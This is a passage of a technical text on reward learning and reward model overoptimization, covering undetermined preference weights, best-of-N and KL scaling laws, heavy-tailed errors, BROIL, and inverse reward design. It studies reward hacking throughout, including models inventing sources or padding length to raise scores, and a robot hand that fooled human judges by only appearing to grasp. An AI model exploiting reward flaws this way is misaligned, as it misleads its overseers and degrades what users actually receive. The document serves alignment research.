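P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)), where x = φ(A) − φ(B)

−∇² log P = P(1 − P) · x xᵀ

The second line divides the numerator and denominator by exp(w·φ(A)). The third gives the curvature of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights. Both depend on the two answers' features only through their difference x, so the comparisons serve as the demonstrations. If u·x = 0 for every compared pair, adding any multiple of u to the weights does not change the probability of any of these comparisons, so u is an undetermined direction.

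Some of these directions are harmless. A feature of the prompt alone has the same value for both answers, so the comparisons don't determine its weight, but the language model can't change the prompt. But if no compared answer cites a source that doesn't exist, the comparisons don't determine the weight on citing invented sources either, and a language model can easily start citing them.

A few relevant comparisons may not be enough to get the sign of a weight right. Suppose that in nine pairs out of 100,000, one answer invents a source and the two answers are otherwise equal. If the true weight on inventing a source is −0.5, the labeler prefers the answer with the invented source 38% of the time. The fitted weight then has the wrong sign in 22% of cases, despite the 99,991 other comparisons.

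Zhu and colleagues' bound on the fitted weights has the same form as the earlier bound for noisy demonstrators, but it uses the average of x xᵀ over the compared pairs instead of the Hessian. The bound therefore limits the error only along directions in which the compared answers differ.

### Why the best-fitting weights can fail

Suppose a labeler compares answers A and B thousands of times and usually prefers A, but compares C with A only once. C's true score is 1 lower than A's, so the labeler has a 27% chance of preferring C. If the labeler does prefer C, the likelihood keeps rising as C's fitted score goes up. The fit therefore gives C the highest score the program allows, and an optimizer always picks it. Comparing A and B thousands more times doesn't correct C's score.

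Zhu and colleagues proved that more data may not fix such a failure. They constructed a case with four possible answers and a particular way of choosing which to compare. In this case, optimizing the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, for every number of comparisons n above one. Optimizing a pessimistic estimate, which scores each answer at the low end of its plausible range, has a loss that shrinks like 1/√n with high probability. In the example above, a pessimistic estimate would put C far below A, because a single comparison gives so little information about C.

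The pessimistic guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best policy, but not of every other policy. It also assumes fixed features and a true reward that is linear in them. When Zhu and colleagues let the reward depend nonlinearly on its parameters, as in a full neural network, their bound included an error term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows.

### Measuring the strength of optimization

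The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the program returns the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimization.

A more general measure is the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Let q be the share of all possible answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, q is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N·q^(N−1), because the other N − 1 answers must all score lower. If ties never occur,

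KL = E[ log( N·q^(N−1) ) ]

KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[ log q ]

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last line uses the average of log q for the best of N, which is −1/N. The divergence in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is 0.64 for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, often by training it to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A lower β allows a larger divergence. Developers can also fix the divergence in advance, as a KL budget.

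KL divergence does not measure optimization on the same scale across methods. Changing a language model's wording in ways that don't affect the reward increases the KL divergence without optimizing anything, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as this divergence grows. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and optimized a language model against them.

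The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gains well:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model, and b causes the fall. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold reward up to N = 60,000.

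Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, but the two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold reward against the score being optimized. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because it didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. They warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

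A larger language model did not overoptimize more. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the learned score and the gold reward was about the same. This differs from the simulations by Pan and colleagues in the previous section, where larger networks often earned less true reward. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they optimized both against reward models with the same flaws.

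They also worked out what chance errors alone would do. If the score is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high score gives an expected gold reward of

score × Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) ),

with both averages set to zero. This is less than the score, as in the optimizer's curse, but it always rises with the score. Something else must therefore cause the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the compared pairs, the reward model may favor length without limit, although at some point extra length stops helping. In other experiments they saw optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

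The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on the comparisons, so the reward is only implicit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length is probably only one of several features that these models exploit.

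### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but they had no formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt. A policy within a KL budget K of an original policy that knows nothing about the rewards can then gain at most

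σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

So the gain is limited either by how far the policy may move or by how much the comparisons reveal. The proof of the second limit runs as follows, where πᵢ is the probability of choosing answer i and Rᵢ is its true reward:

gain = E[ Σ πᵢ(Rᵢ − m) ], summing over all answers that suit the prompt

gain = E[ Σ πᵢ(Rᵢ − m) ], summing only over those that appear in a comparison

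gain ≤ E[ Z ]

gain ≤ σ √( 2 log(1 + 2pM) )

The second line matters most. If an answer appears in no comparison, the comparisons carry no information about its reward. The answer's expected reward is still m given all the information available to the policy, so choosing it adds πᵢ(m − m) = 0. Z is the highest value of Rᵢ − m among the suitable compared answers, or zero if none is positive, and no policy can do better than always finding that answer. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The expected maximum of normal draws grows only like the square root of the logarithm of their number.

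The limit therefore rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 0.01, it is 4.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and 4.7σ for 3 million. Aouad and colleagues constructed a set of comparisons that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. They recommend increasing the KL budget like log(pM), which for best-of-N means increasing N in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The zero in the second line depends on rewards being independent, but a real reward model scores new answers by the features they share with old ones. Applying the same reasoning to features gives a weaker result. If compared answers never differ along some direction, a change along it has an expected gain of zero, provided that good and bad effects are equally likely. For things that competent writers avoid, like inventing sources, the expected gain is probably negative.

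The theorem also does not predict that stronger optimization will lower the true reward. If every answer's learned score equaled its expected true reward given the comparisons, stronger optimization would at worst stop helping. The true reward falls only if the fit scores some answers higher than the evidence supports, which can happen because of how the software fills in undetermined weights.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

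More comparisons thus bring diminishing returns, but the exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest model, √log M and log M fit the data about equally well, but √log M fits better for the two larger models. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit was still between 94.7% and 96.3%.

The experiment does not test the step about absent answers. All the test prompts were new, so practically none of the test answers had appeared in a comparison. The gains came from shared features, which the proof leaves out. Aouad and colleagues also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the benefit may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

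### A reward that is wrong only outside the familiar directions

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) analyze a case closer to undetermined weights. They describe each answer by a feature vector y and assume that the learned weights are exactly right on a small subspace V, a set of directions that typical answers cover. Outside V, the learned weights can be anything, while the true reward doesn't depend on those directions. They also assume that the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The proof also requires the parts of an answer inside and outside V to be uncorrelated, which these assumptions don't guarantee.

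Let s be the standard deviation of the true reward, e that of the error, and G the average maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about √(2 log N). Then

true reward of the truly best answer = s·G

true reward of the best-of-N answer = s·G / √(1 + e²/s²)

If the error varies as much as the true reward, best-of-N gets 71% of the possible gain in true reward. If the error varies three times as much, it gets 32%. The true reward still rises with N, so this model explains why best-of-N falls short of the possible gain but not why accuracy falls.

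The true reward cannot fall in the model, but in an actual answer, correctness has a ceiling, while length or confident phrasing can keep increasing. If these crowd out correctness, the true reward falls late in the optimization, as in the two-feature case in the previous section.

Yu and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty for distance from V. Write y_out and ŵ_out for the parts of the answer and of the learned weights that lie outside V. If λ is at least the length of ŵ_out, then

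score(y) = ŵ·y − λ‖y_out‖ ≤ w*·y

w*·y_best − w*·y_pick ≤ w*·y_best − score(y_best)

E[ w*·y_best − w*·y_pick ] ≤ λ · E‖y_out‖

The first line holds because the error ŵ_out·y_out is at most ‖ŵ_out‖·‖y_out‖, so the penalized score never exceeds the true reward. In the second line, y_best is the answer with the highest true reward and y_pick is the one with the highest penalized score. The true reward of y_pick is at least its penalized score, which is at least the penalized score of y_best. The third line takes averages and uses the fact that y_best is typical outside V.

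The final bound does not grow with N, but the true reward of the best answer does, so the loss becomes a negligible share of the best possible reward. Yu and colleagues' full theorem covers the realistic case where nobody knows V. A second network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed network on answers from V, and its prediction error replaces the distance. If the networks are large enough, the advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least as fast as √log N.

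The assumption that people care about nothing outside V is strong. The driver in the earlier example cared about the verge, and the inferred reward was wrong because it left the verge out. In such a case, a large enough λ would still keep the penalized score below the true reward. But the best answer could lie far outside V, and the guarantee of nearly matching it would no longer hold.

In the experiments, a small language model solved problems with known correct answers. The penalty measured how badly a second network, trained on typical answers to grade-school problems, predicted the reward model's internal features. The table shows percent accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

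| Problems | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the drop on the grade-school problems. On the two harder sets, adding the reward model's score to the penalty gave worse results than the penalty alone.

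A comparison by Yu and colleagues supports the explanation based on unfamiliar directions. Their method uses the reward model's own features to measure how unfamiliar an answer is, and it reached 81.0% accuracy on the grade-school problems at N = 512. When they used random features instead, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. It therefore seems to matter that an answer is unusual in the features the reward model uses.

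Part of the benefit may come simply from formatting. The prompts required the final answer in a fixed format, and the penalty favored answers that followed it. For one problem, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer that lacked the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems the penalty works partly by filtering out badly formatted answers. An instruction to check the format might achieve some of the same gain.

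### Errors that more comparisons don't fix

Labelers can make systematic mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people judging it could not tell this from a real grasp, so they rewarded it. Such comparisons do determine the weight, but at the wrong value, and more comparisons from the same people only make that value more precise. Random mistakes are less serious because they average out, as the noisy labels did in Aouad and colleagues' experiment.

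In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell even though the gold labels were perfectly consistent, so overoptimization doesn't require systematic labeling mistakes. But the experiments can't show how much labelers' mistakes add to overoptimization in practice, because the gold reward is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

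*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a different cause, errors with a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one in a million of the original language model's answers has a score that is too high by 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.08 nats. If instead one answer in a trillion has a score that is too high by a million, giving such answers once in 100,000 times also adds 10, and the divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

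Kwa and colleagues proved that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero. Its true reward then stays at about the original model's level, so a KL penalty offers no protection. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward, without limit if the true reward has no upper limit.

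When weights are undetermined, the error in the inferred reward isn't independent of the true reward. In the driving example, each unit of verge lowered the true reward by 2 but left the inferred reward unchanged, so the error grew by 2. Selecting for a larger error therefore lowered the true reward. Undetermined weights can cause this loss even when the error has light tails.

The two causes should also affect the answers differently. With a heavy tail, a few bizarre answers account for most of the gain in score, and the rest don't change. An undetermined weight is more likely to shift many answers slightly in the same direction, for example by making them all longer.

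Kwa and colleagues checked two reward models and found mostly light tails. On 16,000 ordinary answers from a chat model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for overoptimization in models like these, although scores on random text were ambiguous and other reward models could behave differently.

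### Features that the reward model has to learn

Training a reward model also changes its features, which a linear description leaves out. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models suffered less overoptimization with the same 90,000 comparisons. That would be surprising if the only problem were a lack of evidence about fixed features, since more features can mean more undetermined directions. A larger pretrained network probably has better features, so what it learns from compared answers carries over to new ones.

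In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, training a reward model four times on the same comparisons didn't change the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Undetermined weights could explain this result, because repeating the same comparisons can't determine a weight that they leave open. Ordinary estimation error could also explain it, since that shrinks with more data too.

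Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyze feature learning when the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input. A two-layer network first learns the direction and then fits how the reward varies along it. The network learns from noisy scores instead of comparisons, and training weights each example in proportion to exp(score/β), so high-scoring examples count more. An example that scores 3 points higher than another counts 20 times as much at β = 1 and 403 times as much at β = 0.5.

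If β is too low during the first stage, the network concentrates on a few misleading examples before finding the hidden direction. Higuchi and colleagues proved that keeping β above a fixed threshold prevents this, however many dimensions the input has. After the first stage, a lower β lets the final policy pursue high rewards more strongly but also amplifies the remaining errors in the fit. The useful range of β shrinks if an imperfect reward model supplies the training weights.

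The inputs in this model vary in every direction, so no direction is undetermined. Strong optimization can still backfire when data are limited, because small errors matter more in the rare regions it selects. Unlike the error in an undetermined weight, these errors shrink with more data of the same kind.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, attribute this failure to reward models that stay fixed while the language model changes. Their method feeds the language model's internal state into the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model throughout training. This added 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points to the share of answers judged better than a reference on a standard test, compared with the same training without the method.

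The method uses no new human judgments. It labels the answers that the reward model scores highest as preferred and those it scores lowest as rejected, so it can't detect when people dislike something the reward model scores highly. Its gains therefore suggest that some overoptimization comes from poorly adapted features rather than missing judgments. This evidence is indirect, because the method also pushes the scores of different answers further apart, which might help training for other reasons.

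Fresh judgments should help more where evidence is missing. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting the optimization into k equal steps and refitting the reward model before each one. Their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k if a and b stay the same and the steps' distances add up to d. The refitting reduces only the part of the loss that comes from b. They did not test this prediction.

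### What an ensemble can and cannot reveal

Developers often test for uncertain scores with an ensemble of separately fitted reward models. If the models score an answer differently, developers can lower its score. Yu and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

Comparing models misses some errors because of how fitting software fills in undetermined weights. Models that keep their different random starting values along an undetermined direction disagree there. But a penalty on large weights sets all of those values to zero, so the models agree perfectly despite having no evidence about that direction.

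Disagreement among reward models is a useful warning that evidence is missing, but agreement doesn't show that a score is right. The models can all agree on a wrong score because the labelers were wrong and every model learned the same mistake. They can also do so because they all started from the same pretrained network, and that network has no feature for what matters.

Errors that different models share can also distort the experiments with gold rewards. Gao and colleagues took both their gold reward model and their fitted ones from the GPT-3 family, and they warn that reward models may be strongly correlated. If both made the same error, the gold reward would not fall when the language model exploited it. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family, which makes shared errors less likely. But both families learned from large amounts of human text, so only human judgments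 could reveal any errors they still share.

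## Choosing an objective that does not lean on undetermined weights

Even after we identify the undetermined weights, they can affect which policy a planner chooses. The planner needs a single score for each policy, and some ways of computing that score depend much less on those weights than others do.

The driver from the earlier sections is a small test case. The driver's choices put the jolt weight between −6 and −2/3 and leave the verge weight undetermined. A planner can keep to the driver's usual route or take one of two new ones. The smoother route changes the features by Δ = (0.4, −0.1, 0), and the verge route by Δ = (0.8, 0, 4). Under the true weights of (1, −1, −2), the smoother route gains 0.5 and the verge route loses 7.2.

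### Matching the demonstrator

The most cautious objective is feature matching, Abbeel and Ng's method from the background section:

minimize ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

It picks the usual route, for a gain of 0, whatever the undetermined weights are.

The method gives up every improvement on the expert, including the smoother route. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano points out that it also copies every quirk of the expert that the features can measure. The learner can even do much worse than the expert if it can't match the expert exactly. Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star in a video game, and the learner can't. Collecting stars then separates the human from the learner, so the algorithm may put all its weight on stars. A learner that trains for stars may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as high as the human.

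Christiano suggests that the human look at the weights and stop collecting stars. He also doubts that imitation must stop at human level, since the demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. This would raise the standard the learner copies, but the learner still could not improve on it.

### Maximizing the worst case

A planner can depart from the demonstrator and still be safe if it judges each policy by the compatible weights that are worst for it:

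maximize over π: [ minimum over compatible w of w·(μ(π) − μ_E) ]

Copying the demonstrator scores 0 under all weights, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the true weights are among the compatible ones, the planner can't do worse than the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire used an early version of this objective in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assuming only that the designer knows the sign of each weight.

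In the example, someone first has to limit the verge weight, say to between −2 and 2. The verge route then scores 0.8 − 8 = −7.2, while the smoother route still scores 0.47, so the planner takes the smoother route. It would do so with any limit above about 0.08.

As the limit on the verge weight grows, the objective approaches a rule that leaves every undetermined combination of features unchanged and maximizes the worst case over the rest. This rule needs no limit on the verge weight, but it is strict. If the smoother route also clipped the verge for 0.3 units, even a limit of 2 would make its worst case 0.47 − 0.6 = −0.13, and the planner would stay on the usual route.

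Small changes like this add up. If a new policy shifts 20 undetermined features by 0.05 each, and each weight lies between −2 and 2, the worst case subtracts 2 from its score. Most policies in a realistic environment change many things slightly, so scoring policies only by their worst case can rule out nearly all of them.

### From the worst case to the average

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway because it considers only unlikely disasters. Their method, BROIL, lets a designer choose how much the bad cases count. It starts from a probability distribution over the weights, usually a posterior from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, so the gain X = w·Δ of each policy also has a distribution. The score is

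λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[X]

where λ is between 0 and 1. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of X over its worst cases, such as the worst 5% for α = 0.95.

A related measure, value at risk, is the highest gain among those worst cases, so it ignores how bad the others are. Suppose the verge weight is 0 with probability 99% and −7 with probability 1%, and the jolt weight is −1. The verge route's mean gain is 0.52, slightly more than the smoother route's 0.5. The verge route's value at risk is 0.8, because the −7 weight has a probability below 5%. Its conditional value at risk is −4.8, because the −7 weight makes up a fifth of the worst 5%.

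Conditional value at risk is also easier to optimize. Brown and colleagues use the formula

CVaR_α[X] = maximum over σ of ( σ − E[ max(0, σ − X) ] / (1 − α) )

which works for a finite sample of weight vectors and turns the whole problem into a linear program. Maximizing value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

If X has a normal distribution, its conditional value at risk at α = 0.95 is its mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. The BROIL score is then a penalized mean:

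score = mean − c · standard deviation, with c = 2.06 · (1 − λ)

If the verge weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the jolt weight stays at −1, the verge route's gain has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 4. Even a light penalty of c = 0.1 lowers its score to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, below the smoother route's 0.5. The planner prefers the verge route only if c is below 0.075.

With c = 0, the planner maximizes the mean:

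E[w·Δ] = E[w]·Δ = 1·0.8 + (−1)·0 + 0·4 = 0.8

Averaging over all possible weights gives the same result as planning with the average weights. So even if the analyst has described the uncertainty about the verge perfectly, the planner again uses a verge weight of zero and takes the verge route.

| Objective | Usual route | Smoother route | Verge route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | – | – | – | usual |
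| Worst case, verge weight within ±2 | 0 | 0.47 | −7.2 | smoother |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 | −7.5 | smoother |
| Mean minus 0.1 standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | smoother |
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | verge |

For the verge route, a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations has the same effect as lowering the mean of the verge weight from 0 to −0.1. If a policy reduces verge driving, however, the lower mean favors it, while the penalty still counts against it because the penalty applies to any change in an undetermined feature, in either direction. An analyst who has reason to think verge driving is bad should include that belief in the prior.

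The penalty depends on the width of the prior, just as the worst case depends on the limit. If the verge weight had a standard deviation of 0.5, the verge route would score 0.6 under the same penalty, and the planner would take it. The score also has to include the mean. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a risk-averse policy as one whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. A planner that only minimized the variance of the gain would never leave the usual route, because that route's gain doesn't vary.

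Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a machine that ages through four states. In each state, the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. A planner that maximized the mean over 2,000 sampled rewards never replaced anything. One that maximized only the conditional value at risk always replaced parts in the last state and sometimes in the two states before it. Blending the two objectives gave a slightly lower average reward than maximizing the mean alone, but much milder worst cases.

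This result shows that BROIL optimizes its intended objective, but Brown and colleagues evaluated the policies using the same distribution that BROIL used for planning. If that distribution is wrong, BROIL's protection is unreliable, and they say that the method does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to policies trained by gradient steps and reports large gains over other imitation methods when limited demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous.

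### When a designer wrote the weights

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even when a designer writes the reward by hand and gives every feature a definite weight, those weights are only evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward contains no penalty for lava, and the robot drives straight through lava when it meets it.

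Their model assumes that designers tend to write weights that work well in the environment they have in mind. Let w̃ be the written weights and μ̃ the robot's feature expectations when it plans with them in that training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( κ · w*·μ̃ )

where a larger κ means a more reliable designer. This is the noisy choice rule again, with a reward function in place of an action and 1/κ in place of the temperature. By Bayes' rule,

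P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp( κ · w*·μ̃ ) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) = sum over every w′ the designer could have written of exp( κ · w*·μ(w′) )

Here μ(w′) denotes the feature expectations that w′ would have produced in training. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total is always zero. The true lava weight therefore affects neither the exponent nor Z, and its posterior is the same as its prior whether the designer writes a lava weight of 0 or −100.

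Computing Z is hard because every term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up the terms for a random sample of reward functions. The other replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over paths, where f is again a path's feature totals:

Z(w*) ≈ [ sum over paths of exp( w*·f ) ]^κ

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · [ exp( w*·μ̃ ) / sum over paths of exp( w*·f ) ]^κ

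The bracketed term in the second line is the probability of one demonstration with feature totals μ̃ under the maximum entropy model. The approximation therefore treats a written reward as κ demonstrations of the behavior it produces in training, so the earlier methods for finding undetermined directions also apply to hand-written rewards.

To use the posterior, the robot draws a sample of weight vectors from it and maximizes the worst case. It can take the minimum once for the whole path or separately at every step:

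whole path: maximize min over w of Σ_t w·φ(s_t)

each step: maximize Σ_t min over w of w·φ(s_t)

Suppose the sample contains only two weight vectors. One values lava at −2 and ice at 2, and the other does the reverse. A path that crosses one cell of each totals 0 under both, so the whole-path version gives it no penalty. The step-by-step version scores it −4. That score is lower than the total under either weight vector, but the step-by-step version was substantially more robust in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the whole-path version does worse because it needs one sampled vector that gives every kind of terrain a low value, and a small sample may not contain one.

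### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared the share of test runs in which a robot using their method entered lava with the share for a robot that took the written reward literally.

In the simplest test, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In a second test, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but on the test maps lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. This is a simple model of reward hacking, because the written reward might rely on the sensor that registers lava as the target. The robot that used the posterior entered lava less often in both tests. In the second, it went to the target that registered as the target on both sensors.

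These tests are easier because somebody had already listed lava as a feature. In a harder pair of tests, the robot received only 50 measurements per cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten about lava.

In one version, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three known terrains turned these values into weights on the measurements. The robot still largely avoided lava, because rewards that would penalize lava's unusual measurements were as plausible as the fitted one. In the other version, a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target. All methods did much worse, because the classifier had no category for lava and could label lava as the target.

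The 50-measurement test is the best evidence that the approach can work without a label for the danger. But it worked because lava's measurements differed from those of familiar terrain. If a danger has the same measurements as dirt, no distribution over the weights will reveal it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the approach needs some linear reward to come close to the true one, which is unlikely if, for example, the features are a cell's red, green and blue values.

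### Why a worst case needs a reference point

Adding the same constant to the features of every option can change which option has the best worst case, though not which has the highest mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions, in which the features are shifted so that the second action's are all zero. The second action's reward is then zero under any weights, so it has the better worst case unless the first action is better under every weight vector. Shifting the features so that the first action's are zero instead gives the first action this advantage. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the choice of action shouldn't depend on it.

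The choice of baseline also changes which route the planner takes. If we measure gains from the driver's usual route, the smoother route's worst case is 0.47 and the verge route's is −7.2, so the planner takes the smoother route. If we instead measure gains from the verge route, with the same limits on the weights, the verge route scores 0 by definition. The smoother route has 4 units less of verge, which is a loss of 8 if the driver loves the verge, and its worst case is −8.3. The cautious planner therefore takes the verge route.

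Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points for measuring reward. Measuring from the initial state makes the robot stay in place when it is very uncertain. Measuring from μ̃ makes it fall back on the behavior that the written reward produced in training. The third option subtracts the log of the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths, which favors paths that do well compared with the alternatives under every weight vector. Measuring from μ̃ worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

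Brown and colleagues also showed this effect in a small grid, where one demonstration avoided red cells without revealing how bad they are. BROIL then planned a route from a corner where the shortest way out led through red. It avoided red altogether when it maximized the conditional value at risk of the gain over the demonstrator. With total reward in place of that gain, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because the longer way crossed more white cells, which might also be costly.

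Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general form of the worst-case approach. They define a loss for each use of a learned reward and choose the option that minimizes the largest loss over all compatible rewards. This minimum worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the intended use. If it is too large, no method can guarantee a good result without more data, and the alternative is to accept a weaker guarantee.

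In their small experiment, they used six pieces of feedback about a person called Alice to estimate how strongly she preferred one policy to another. Rewards compatible with this feedback could give any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, half the maximum error of 1.64 for an arbitrary compatible reward. The true answer was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers.

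A midpoint is also a poor guide to which route to take. With the verge weight within ±2, the verge route's gain ranges from −7.2 to 8.8, with a midpoint of 0.8. The smoother route's gain ranges from 0.47 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.73, so comparing midpoints again favors the verge route.

For planning, Lazzati and Metelli measure regret, the loss relative to the best policy for each reward. In the example, this makes missing a very good verge route about as bad as taking a very bad one. The planner minimizes its largest regret by taking the verge route on half of all trips, at an average true loss of about 3.4. Regret is a sensible standard when the limits on the weights reflect real knowledge, but measuring relative to the demonstrator is safer when the limits are wide only because there is no evidence.

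### Limiting the departure from the demonstrator

Another approach keeps the inferred reward and penalizes policies that behave very differently from a base policy, such as the demonstrator's. Language model developers already do this with a KL penalty. *Correlated Proxies* derives a penalty from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Rescale both so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, and call them R̂ and R. Then

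R̂ = r·R + √(1 − r²) · e

E_π[R̂] = r·E_π[R] + √(1 − r²) · E_π[e]

E_π[e] ≤ √χ²

E_π[R] ≥ ( E_π[R̂] − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ) / r

The first line splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error e, which has standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the true reward under the base policy. The second takes the average under the new policy π. The third follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far π's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. The last line combines the others into a lower bound on the true gain.

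The planner therefore maximizes the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², and the penalty is smaller when r is higher. If a policy scores higher than the base policy on this objective, its true reward must also be higher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

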